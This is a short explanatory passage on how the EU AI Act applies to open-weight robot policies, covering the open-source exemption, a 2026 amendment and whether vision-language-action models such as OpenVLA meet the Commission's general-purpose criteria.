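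The AI Act exempts many systems released under free and open-source licences. A licence that ends when the user removes a guardrail may not qualify, because it restricts how people can modify the model. The exemption also doesn't cover a company that sells a high-risk system containing an open-weight policy. Lawmakers negotiating the 2026 amendment disagreed about how far the Act should apply directly to machinery, so robot makers can't rely on the 2024 text.

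Most VLAs are probably not general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest two criteria: training that took more than $10^{23}$ operations, and the ability to generate language, images or video. OpenVLA's robot training would have taken only about $2.4\times10^{22}$ operations even if the processors had run at their theoretical top speed, and the model outputs movements. The language model inside a VLA might qualify separately, but the duties would then fall mainly on that model's developer.
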